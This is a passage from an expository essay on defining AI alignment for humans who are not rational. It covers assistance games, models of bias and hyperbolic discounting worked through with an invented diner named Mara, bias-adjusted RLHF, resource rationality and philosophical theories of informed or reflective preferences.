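# What it means for a rational agent to be aligned with irrational humans

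## Rational agents, irrational people and the usual definition of alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. "Values" is too vague a term to design a system from, so most researchers use a more precise concept from economics, preferences. They treat a person's values as her preferences, and consider a system aligned with her when it satisfies those preferences as far as it can. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this the preferentist approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject it, but find that it underlies most work in the field.

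The economist's concept of "preference" is hard to apply to people because it belongs to a theory of rational choice, and psychologists have spent decades documenting that people do not fit that theory. Engineers may manage to build machines that do.

### What "rational" means for the machine

AI researchers use "rational" in several senses, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no definition that serves every purpose. This section uses the sense from decision theory, which concerns how an agent's preferences fit together. It sets almost no limits on what the agent can prefer, so an agent that cares only about collecting string can be perfectly rational.

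The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard version in 1944. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability, and they asked four things of them. In plain words, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), these are:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, liking one more or both equally.
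- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility, at the same probability, into two options does not change which of them she prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when someone could assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

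Mara, an invented office worker, values a salad dinner at 10, doughnuts at 6 and no dinner at 0. The 6 means that she would be indifferent between doughnuts for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of salad and a 40% chance of going hungry, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. It doesn't measure how much pleasure the doughnuts would give her. Only the relative distances between the values are meaningful, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

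An old argument for obeying the transitivity axiom is that violating it exposes a person to a sure loss. Someone who likes B at least as much as A, C at least as much as B, and yet A strictly more than C will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money to get A back. She ends up with what she started with but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

The other axioms are more open to dispute. The economist Maurice Allais posed the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In one version, an organiser draws one ticket from a hundred. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The organiser then cancels the $2,400 prize on the same 66 tickets in both options. This leaves a choice between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many people now prefer the $2,500. Switching violates independence because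 both options changed in the same way, and no assignment of utilities fits both choices. Yet plenty of people see nothing irrational in switching. Completeness is also disputed, since it is far from obvious that a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

Expected utility is nonetheless "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will conform to it. A later theorem, by the statistician Leonard Savage, covers cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. It shows that an agent whose preferences are consistent enough behaves as though it had beliefs and utilities and used them to maximise expected utility. No real machine does this perfectly,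 because computation takes time. As an idealisation, a "rational" machine is one that forms beliefs and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

### Alignment as an assistance game

That leaves open whose utility the machine should maximise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed that it should maximise the person's own. The paper's formal definition of the alignment problem, now commonly called the assistance game, is the one theorists still mostly use.

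The game has two players, a human and a robot, and a reward function that the robot doesn't fully know. At the start, the human observes the part that the robot does not. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. So the robot has no separate interest to pursue, but it also doesn't acquire the human's tastes. A robot that watches someone every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself.

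Write U for the person's utility function and *b* for the behaviour the machine has seen so far. In the simplest case, with one action left to take, an aligned machine chooses the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_U P(U \mid b)\,U(a), \qquad \text{where } P(U \mid b) \propto P(b \mid U)\,P(U).$$

P(U) is the machine's prior belief about what she wants. P(*b* | U) is a model of how likely she would have been to act as she did if U were what she wanted. If more steps remain, the machine also has reason to ask questions and watch the results, because better information about U helps both players.

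In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she were acting alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that starts with no idea of her preferences, and assumes she is acting alone, will infer from two paperclips that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that she cares about both, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she does better overall by making the slightly less valuable pair herself. Even a perfectly rational person's choices therefore need not show her preferences in the direct way that economists call revealed preference, and the robot has to know whether she is choosing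 only for herself or also trying to inform it.

For years researchers could solve such games only in toy settings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to house-building in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. In simulation, a model of a human player working alone took about 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house on average. With the assistant, it took 158 actions and the pair completed 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help. This is good evidence that a machine can serve a goal it cannot see, but not that people generally have such goals, because the human player in this game can see what the finished house should look like.

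The definition rests on two assumptions. One is that U exists, meaning that what the machine is uncertain about has the structure of a utility function. In the 2016 game, U never changes. Recent work has loosened this only a little. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still begins from an objective that the human knows and the robot does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the preference differ from round to round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) may depart furthest from the 2016 game, because its human does not yet know what she likes and finds out by trying things, but it still assumes that her reward function exists before she learns it.

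The other assumption is that behaviour depends on U roughly as the machine's P(*b* | U) describes. The human need not choose perfectly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to solve the game without assuming that she is rational. But the machine still needs a model of how she chooses, and it will misread her if that model is wrong.

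*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which asks when a robot would let a person turn it off, explicitly assumes that the person acts, at least probabilistically, in accordance with a utility function, but that she cannot write it down. The most common way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on the same two assumptions. People compare a model's outputs, and the developers fit a reward function to the comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the premise of this method as a latent reward function that lies behind what people say they prefer. When there are many people, there are many such functions, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the impossibility theorems of voting theory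 then apply.

### Five ways people depart from the model

People fail to fit this picture in at least five ways, and the damage is not the same in each.

Random error does the least. A tired shopper picks up the dearer of two nearly identical cartons of milk, and next week she might as easily get it right. The usual model of such slips is Boltzmann rationality, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is

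$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}.$$

The sum runs over all the options, and where outcomes are uncertain, U(*c*) is an expected utility. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the option with the highest utility. Suppose Mara had to choose between salad, with a utility of 10, and doughnuts, with a utility of 6, both available now. She would take the doughnuts by mistake about 2% of the time with β = 1, and about 40% of the time with β = 0.1. Mistakes also become more likely as the options get closer in value. At β = 1, she would choose a dinner worth 9.5 over the salad 38% of the time. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) identifies this property as the important thing the formula gets right, while granting that the formula misses much else.

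The model cannot represent systematic errors. As long as β is above zero, it always gives a better option a higher probability than a worse one, so it cannot describe a person who takes the worse option most of the time.

Systematic bias can lead people to repeat mistakes that work against their own goals. For example, a physician sees asthma on a patient's chart, fixates on it, and discounts later signs of heart failure. She wants the patient to recover, but she would make the same mistake with the next patient. Horter and colleagues, who use this example, object that models with a single fixed β treat such errors as uniform noise.

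Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tried to classify biases by starting from the equation that an ideal planner solves. The planner scores each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, averaged over the possible outcomes, and picks the action with the highest score. Changing one part of the equation produces a recognisable human bias. A planner that overestimates the odds of good outcomes is optimistic, one that counts losses more than gains is loss-averse, and one that ignores rewards beyond the near future is myopic. They call a person irrational if her planner, the process that turns what she wants into what she does, falls short of the best available policy for at least one thing she might want. The definition is clear, but it measures failure against a reward function that the observer must already know. Chan and colleagues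 had to use simulated people because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function.

A false belief can produce the same acts even when the planning is sound. For example, someone might walk across town to eat at a noodle shop, not knowing that it closed last month. Her route is sensible given what she wants and believes, but an observer who assumes she knows about the closure will wrongly infer that she wanted something else, such as a long walk.

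Limited computation is different again, because it need not be a failing. Someone looking for a flat might set a standard and take the first one that meets it. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, called this satisficing, and thought people do it because they lack the time, knowledge and mental capacity to find the best option. Looking at every flat in the city might well take more time and effort than a better flat is worth. The choice differs from an ideal maximiser's, but it may still be as good as anyone with the same resources could make.

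All of these affect only the link between U and behaviour. Inconsistent or incomplete preferences are worse because they put U itself in doubt. Someone who cannot rank a job near her ageing parents against a better one abroad may have no ranking of the two. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, so in a month they will reverse their preference.

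### Mara's dinner

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a reversal of this sort into a story about a walker, a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop, and Mara's case is adapted from theirs. At noon she plans her afternoon. She will pass a doughnut shop at three, and she can have her salad dinner at five. Like the people with the $100, she discounts hyperbolically, which means that delay costs her a great deal at first and less and less after that:

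$$\text{value now} = \frac{\text{reward}}{1 + \text{delay in hours}}.$$

| Time | Doughnuts (reward 6, at three) | Salad (reward 10, at five) |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 6 / 4 = 1.50 | 10 / 6 = 1.67 |
| One o'clock | 6 / 3 = 2.00 | 10 / 5 = 2.00 |
| Three o'clock, at the shop | 6 / 1 = 6.00 | 10 / 3 = 3.33 |

At noon she prefers the salad and sets out to get it. By one she is indifferent. At the shop she strongly prefers the doughnuts, and she goes in. Neither meal has changed, and she has learned nothing new. An agent who discounted by the same percentage every hour would never reverse her preference, because the salad always comes two hours after the doughnuts and only that gap would matter. Evans and colleagues call an agent like her Naive because she does not foresee her change of mind. A Sophisticated agent would take a longer route to avoid the shop.

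It is hard to say which of the five departures this is. If the 10 and the 6 measure what Mara really wants, then her discounting is a bias that loses her 4 units of utility. If the discounted values measure what she wants, she has made no mistake at either moment, but her preferences are inconsistent over time.

Now give Mara an assistant on her phone. Suppose it knows every number in the table, so that ignorance is not the problem, and that at three it can order the doughnuts, hold her to the salad, or say something. "Maximise Mara's utility" does not settle the matter, because the instruction does not specify which ranking counts as hers. There are four main proposals for what alignment would then require:

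- The assistant should serve the preferences behind her mistakes, which here means treating the discounting as an error and helping her get to the salad.
- It should serve what she would want on reflection, with better information and time to think, whether or not that turns out to be the salad.
- It should respect the choice she actually makes, and so order the doughnuts.
- It should follow standards that people could agree on for an assistant in its position, such as reminding her once of her plan and then doing as she asks.

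## Serving the preferences behind people's mistakes

If Mara's stop at the doughnut shop was a mistake, there must be something she wanted more. The most developed account of alignment with irrational people starts from this idea. On this account, people have real preferences but act on them badly because they are impatient, misinformed or short of time. A machine serves them by modelling their errors, using that model to infer what they wanted, and maximising that.

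Write *R* for her reward function (the machine-learning name for a utility function), *d* for her planner and π for her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. Then

$$\pi = d(R).$$

The machine observes part of the human's policy π, and on this account it is aligned when it acts to maximise her reward function *R*. Copying π would copy her errors too. Inferring *R* directly from π, as the theory of revealed preference does, would assume that her planner *d* never fails. In the assistance game, the planner supplies P(*b* | U), the probability of her behaviour *b* given her utility function U, so a better model of her planner gives the machine a better estimate of what to maximise.

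### Why look behind behaviour

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it, and wishes she could quit. A program could perfectly predict when she will smoke and still be wrong about what she values. If it concluded that she loves smoking and kept her supplied with cigarettes, she could fairly complain, probably by saying that this isn't what she really wants.

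People already infer each other's goals from mistakes. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) cites work from 1995 in which children as young as 18 months inferred a goal from a failed attempt. An adult who sees a stranger pull at a door marked "push" concludes that he wants to get through it, not that he likes pulling.

Goals also carry over to new situations in a way that habits don't. Chan and colleagues consider the objection that a machine could imitate a competent person without learning what she wants. Imitation works while the machine has her abilities and faces her situation. Once it has a different body, or the same action starts to have different consequences, it needs information about the goals behind her behaviour. They construct a case in which a machine needs the exact reward function to act well after such a change,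 but watching a perfectly rational person would reveal nothing about that function.

A machine also doesn't always share the limits that produced the error. Horter and colleagues point out that people use mental shortcuts to trade accuracy for speed, and that a language model isn't under the same pressure. The model therefore has less reason to take the shortcut, and a user who trusts its answers may be worse off if it does.

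This account also gives "mistake" a definite meaning and size. If Mara really prefers the salad, her mistake lost her 4 units of utility. Someone who equates her preference with her choice cannot say that she lost anything. All of this requires that *R* exists, and critics doubt that each person has a consistent inner agent beneath their errors.

### What Mara's afternoon reveals

Suppose Mara's assistant doesn't know whether salad is worth 10 to her and doughnuts 6, or the reverse, and considers the two equally likely. It assumes she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. It has seen her set out for the salad at noon and buy doughnuts at three.

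The probability of each of these acts depends on the planner. One version of the assistant ignores discounting and applies the formula to the plain values. Another accounts for Mara's hyperbolic discounting and applies the formula to the values as they looked to her at the time.

| Planner | What she did | Probability if she prefers salad | Probability if she prefers doughnuts |
|---|---|---|---|
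| No discounting | Bought doughnuts at three | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| No discounting | Set out for salad at noon | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Bought doughnuts at three | 0.935 | 0.9997 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Set out for salad at noon | 0.542 | 0.182 |

Because the hypotheses began equally probable, the new probability of the salad hypothesis under Bayes' rule is its share of the total in each row. If the assistant ignores discounting and sees only the purchase, it gets 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.982), or about 0.02, and is nearly certain that she prefers doughnuts. The noon choice is equally strong evidence that she prefers salad, so adding it brings the probability back to 0.50, where it started.

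With discounting in the model, the purchase alone leaves the probability that Mara prefers salad at about 0.48. It is weak evidence because, whichever food she prefers, she would almost certainly buy doughnuts when they are in front of her and the salad is two hours away. Her choice at noon to set out for the salad is more informative. At that distance, she would be only slightly more likely than not to make that choice if she preferred salad, but she would rarely make it if she preferred doughnuts. Multiplying the likelihoods of the two choices under each hypothesis and comparing the products gives a probability of about 0.74 that she prefers salad.

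At 0.02, the expected utility is about 9.9 for doughnuts and 6.1 for salad, so the assistant should order the doughnuts. At 0.74, it is about 7.1 for doughnuts and 8.9 for salad, so the assistant should help her get to her dinner.

More data widens the gap. If Mara does the same thing five days running, the assistant that accounts for discounting reaches 0.99, while the one that ignores it stays at 0.50 however long it watches. Under the discounting model, a salad-lover walks past the shop on about 6% of afternoons and a doughnut-lover on about one in 3,000. If Mara walks past even once, that is stronger evidence that she prefers salad than seventy purchases are that she prefers doughnuts.

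Mara did the same things under both planners, so her behaviour alone could not have proved which one was right. The assistant reached the better answer because it had been told in advance that she discounts the future, how steeply she does so, and that she doesn't foresee it.

### Inferring the errors along with the preferences

Evans and colleagues tried to have the machine infer more of this itself. The unknowns in their program are how much the person values each restaurant, her beliefs about which ones are open, whether she discounts hyperbolically and how steeply, whether she foresees her own changes of mind, and how noisy her choices are. The program calculates how likely the observed route would be under different combinations of these, then assigns each combination a probability.

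The tasks are small maps of a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each meal has one value on arrival and another a moment later, which lets the program represent food that is tempting now and disappointing afterwards. In one task, the walker heads towards the café by the shortest route and then turns off into the second doughnut shop. The first branch was closer to where she started, so her route is inefficient whichever meal she prefers. The program infers that either she chooses very noisily or she gave in to a temptation she had not foreseen. In the second case, she must value the café above the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

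In another task, the walker takes a long route to the café. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the noodle shop was closed. One walk isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the program treats both as possible.

The hardest test combines three walks, two that end at a doughnut shop and one that ends at the café. A program that leaves out hyperbolic discounting infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise. The full program, which includes hyperbolic discounting, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because a deliberate detour around a doughnut shop is hard to explain any other way.

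Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. They told 120 participants that the walker knew the neighbourhood, and showed them earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. These participants rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 participants wrote their own explanations without this background. Their three leading explanations for each walk matched the program's, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation. In the three-walk test, 54% of 50 participants thought the walker preferred the café.

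That last figure is close to the program's 0.59, but its margin of error was 7 points, so an even split fits the data too. It is still evidence against the idea that people just count visits, since counting would have favoured the doughnuts. The larger problem is that the program was compared with people's judgments, which may be wrong. The walker is a figure on a map with no real preferences to check, so the experiments show only that the program's inferences about temptation resemble people's. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard of comparison as a priority for later work.

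### When a mistake says more than a good choice

In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a biased person's preferences were often easier to learn than a perfectly rational person's, provided that the observer knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was. The researchers had expected the opposite.

The clearest case is a simulated driver who wants to merge between two slower cars in the next lane without losing speed. Chan and colleagues gave her one of four reward functions, which differed in how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer gained 0.004 of the 1.386 units of information needed to tell them apart. When she planned only three steps ahead, she swerved off the road to overtake the car in front if she cared enough about speed. With this shorter planning, the observer gained 0.696 units,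 about as much as it takes to narrow four equally likely possibilities to two. When she planned five steps ahead, the observer gained 0.562 units.

They also generated 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions in each and tested eight biases at many strengths. For seven of the eight, at least one strength made the person's behaviour more informative than a rational person's. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, in which large gains and losses feel smaller than they are and losses matter more than equal gains. Over 30 observed steps, the most informative person was a fairly strong optimist, followed by someone who treated all the possible results of an action as almost equally likely, and then a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10. These are the best settings for each bias, and many others made inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

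The explanation is that a rational person does the same thing for many different reasons. Chan and colleagues measure informativeness by the mutual information between the reward function and the policy,

$$I(R;\pi) = H(R) - H(R \mid \pi),$$

where H(*R*) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward at the start and H(*R* | π) is what remains once the observer knows the policy. They then prove that the gap between a rational and an irrational person can be as large as one likes. Imagine someone who repeatedly chooses between a treat and nothing. The treat is worth some whole number from 1 upwards, and nothing is worth 0. A rational person always takes the treat, so her policy is the same at every value and reveals nothing about which is correct. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 turns down a treat worth 1 about 27% of the time and a treat worth 6 about 0.2% of the time. Every value produces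 a different rate of refusal, so an observer who knows that rate exactly can work out the value exactly.

This answers one worry about the latent-preference account, that irrational people's preferences might be impossible to infer even in principle. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But an observer needs a precise model of the bias to get the extra information, and an observer with the wrong model can do worse than if it had not observed the person at all.

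### Adjusting for bias in chatbot training

Ordinary RLHF, with its single fixed β, makes no such adjustment. Horter and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she was deeply concerned with discrimination. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. A labeller who makes this mistake while comparing two answers will teach the chatbot to make it too.

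To recover the preference behind the bias, Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β. A language model acting as a judge reads the question, the two answers and the labeller's choice, and estimates the probability *D* that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula then turns this into a reliability score:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-D)}}.$$

Here *t* is the probability of bias at which the program starts to discount a choice, and *k* sets how abruptly it does so. On the larger of the two datasets, *t* was 0.4 and *k* was 30. A choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of about 0.998, and one with a 60% chance gets about 0.002. When β is that close to zero, the program treats the choice as nearly random, so the choice barely affects the reward function.

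The smaller dataset has 205 questions covering eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger has about 29,000 test cases covering 29. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated labellers who usually chose the biased one. They used the resulting reward functions to train a small language model, and counted how often it gave the sound answer on new questions. On the larger dataset, the results were:

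| Biased labels for each sound label | Same β for every choice | β set for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, ordinary training nearly eliminated these answers, while the adjusted version made them more common than before training. A second language model went from 45.8% to 60.0%. Accuracy on an unrelated test of truthfulness barely changed. On the smaller dataset, the adjusted model scored 49.2%, compared with roughly 10% for ordinary training, but there were only 21 test questions, so its lead over the untrained model could be due to chance.

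Accuracy depended on the judge looking at the choice itself. When Horter and colleagues scored only how likely a question was to provoke bias, accuracy on the smaller dataset fell to 9.4%, no better than ordinary training. A program that discounts every answer to the Linda question loses the correct ones, which are the most useful.

These effects are large, but the labellers were simulated, and Horter and colleagues decided in advance that they "really" preferred the correct or least biased answer. That assumption is reasonable for a question about probability, where a labeller presumably wants to be right, but it helps little where no answer key exists. The knowledge of what counts as a mistake also came mostly from the judge. On the larger dataset, the researchers needed 20 labelled examples of each bias so that they could reverse the judge's verdicts where these were consistently backwards.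 The trained model improved by over 80 points on the 21 biases the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by a point at most on the four it could barely detect.

The method also can't infer, as a full model of the planner can, what a suspect choice means when it comes from a person with a particular bias. It can only ignore the choice. In Mara's case, it would discard the doughnut purchase and take her noon choice at face value, which gives a probability of 0.98 that she prefers salad. The model with hyperbolic discounting gives 0.74 because it accounts for the two meals looking almost equally good to her at noon.

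Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrides what people explicitly said. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence is persuasive for the Linda problem but less so for preferences about food, money or time, where finding a pattern in people's choices doesn't establish that the pattern is an error.

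### Mistakes as a sensible use of limited thought

Evans and colleagues modelled two kinds of error, Chan and colleagues eight, and Horter and colleagues relied on published lists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that any such list may omit important biases that psychologists haven't discovered. They would prefer a principle that generates plausible errors, and they find one in resource rationality, the idea that many apparent mistakes come from using limited time and mental effort well.

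Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the principle a mathematical form. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for making a decision. Of all the heuristics *h* that a person's brain can run, the resource-rational one is

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big( E[u(\text{result of } h)] - E[\text{cost of } h] \big).$$

The cost is whatever else she could have done with the same time and attention. She doesn't solve this equation herself, because that would take even more thought. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and experience have mostly solved it for her, leaving her with simple rules that usually work.

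Satisficing, as in the search for a flat, is one such rule. Another is to consider only a few possible outcomes, often the best and the worst. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this may be a reasonable way to use limited attention, even though it can leave people afraid of flying or keen on lottery tickets. An assistant that models a nervous traveller as a noisy maximiser will infer that she hates aeroplanes and book her a two-day train journey. If it instead knows that she is thinking mostly about crashes, it can infer that she wants to arrive quickly and safely, as other travellers do.

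Jacob and colleagues built a program that infers a person's goals together with how much thinking she does. Their opening example is a maze with a blue star and an orange star. The person goes to the orange star when both are easy to reach. When the route to the orange star isn't any longer but is harder to find, she settles for the blue. The Boltzmann formula can't explain the switch, because it depends only on how good each option is, not on how hard that is to work out. A model in which she looks only a few moves ahead can explain it. It also suggests that a better way to help is to give her a hint at the first turning.

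They tested this on simulated maze-walkers who looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead. The program predicted the walkers' exact next move 44% of the time, against 20% for a Boltzmann model, and it recovered how far ahead each one looked almost perfectly. These were ideal conditions, since the walkers followed the same rules that were built into the program. With real people, in chess games and in a game of describing colours, the method matched or beat the Boltzmann model, and its estimates of how much thinking people did correlated with their skill. But chess players all want to win, so the chess result shows that the program can measure a player's limits when the goal is already known, which is easier than discovering both.

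Other researchers have modelled different limits. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. This model lets an observer infer people's goals even from plans that fail. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still learning how to get what she wants, so her early choices are worse evidence than her later ones. They assume either that her average regret shrinks towards zero or that she settles into the best Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring her preferences and prove that no guarantee is possible for others.

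One version of resource rationality leads back to the Boltzmann formula. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes models in which a person weighs expected utility against the effort of departing from her default behaviour, and in which her best policy is therefore partly random. If effort is measured by how much information it takes to move her away from her default probabilities *p*<sub>0</sub>, the solution is

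$$P(c) \propto p_0(c)\, e^{\beta U(c)}.$$

When every option is equally likely by default, this model is exactly Boltzmann rationality. When habit makes some options more likely than others, the model can represent a person who usually takes the worse option, which the plain formula can't. If Mara goes into the doughnut shop 99 times out of 100 when she doesn't stop to think, then with β = 1 she will buy doughnuts about 64% of the time, even when both meals are available at once and salad is worth 4 more to her.

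Resource rationality is easy to overuse, because almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of limits. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* warns against circular reasoning, in which researchers infer limited mental capacity from people's biases and then use it to explain them. It adds that overconfidence and superstition persist even in people who know about them and have plenty of time to do better, so it is hard to attribute them to a lack of knowledge or time. Measuring the limits independently would avoid the circularity, but such measurements don't always support the theory. Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple visual tasks people gather more evidence than the optimal model would, although the usual complaint is that people decide too quickly.

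The claim that evolution has already found the best heuristics is also doubtful. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the adaptation problem resource rationality leaves to evolution is itself intractable, so the theory still depends on an intractable calculation. Lieder and Griffiths expect people's heuristics to fall short of the optimum, and write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are".

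The most serious limit for alignment is that the equation takes *u* as given. It can explain why someone with particular preferences would choose badly, but it doesn't identify those preferences or the parts of her psychology that belong to them. Mara's impatience could be a crude rule for coping with an uncertain future, which the assistant should correct for, or it could be part of what she cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that resource rationality gives more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, and ties their preferences to how they would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed. That would favour the plan Mara made at noon, but it relies on what she would choose under better conditions than the ones she was in.

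## Serving what people would want on reflection

Mara thought more clearly at noon than in front of the doughnuts, but even at noon there was a lot she hadn't considered. She may not have known how each meal would leave her feeling an hour later, and she had probably never asked herself whether she wanted to be someone who plans her dinners. Perhaps the assistant should serve what she would want if she knew these things and had thought them through.

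Serving what a person would want on reflection goes further than inferring the reward function she already has from her mistaken choices. Information and thought can change what she wants, so the machine may serve a preference she has never had. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. Eating it would be good for her, but a machine that studied only her present desires, however accurately, would not find one for pineapple.

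### The informed self as an adviser

Philosophers developed this idea as a theory of what is good for a person. Sobel traces it to John Stuart Mill, who held, roughly, that the better of two options for someone is the one she would prefer if she were fully acquainted with both and set moral considerations aside. Later versions differ on what improvements to imagine in the person and what question the improved person should answer.

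Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) idealizes people relatively little. It counts a desire as rational if the desire would survive what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person's desires are confronted, vividly and repeatedly, with the relevant available information. The standard is what the person herself would then desire, and nobody tells her what is worth wanting. A man who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child would presumably lose the aversion.

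Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, idealises much more. He imagines an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete information about himself and his circumstances, and the ability to choose means to his ends without error. He calls this idealised person A+. Railton asks what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were about to find himself in A's place. He does not ask what A+ wants for himself, because the idealisation may have changed that. For example, A+ has no use for more information, while A may badly need some.

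Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, even knowing how unpleasant he would find them.

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) also treats the ideal self as an adviser, but requires more of her. She must have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she must deliberate correctly, which for Smith includes revising her desires until they fit together. Smith argues that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. Railton expects no such convergence. He accepts that people are built differently and that some may have a real interest in things others find repulsive.

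What a person's ideal self would choose for herself can differ from what she would advise the actual person to do. A Mara with perfect self-control would take the short route to dinner, because she could walk past the doughnut shop without stopping. But she would advise the actual Mara, who lacks that self-control, to go the long way round. An assistant that copied the ideal Mara's choice would send the actual Mara past the shop, where she would be tempted to stop.

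### Why better-informed wishes should count

The philosopher David Enoch objected in 2005 that if a person's desires are what make things good for her, theories like these have no good reason to idealise those desires rather than use the ones she has. Sobel reports Enoch's comparison with a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time is a fact independent of the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong, and charging it would improve nothing. Likewise, improving people's desires seems to make sense only if something other than their desires already determines what is good for them.

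Sobel replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing between. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream would have her cleanse her palate between flavours and taste them in different orders. These steps make sure that she is responding to the ice cream rather than to leftover toothpaste, and they don't assume that one flavour is best independently of her taste.

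This is a convincing reason to correct mistakes about the options, and in cases like Lonnie's it favors serving what people would want on reflection over what they actually choose. It gives less support to the other improvements, because greater intelligence, stronger self-control and more coherent desires may all change what a person wants without her learning anything new about the options.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

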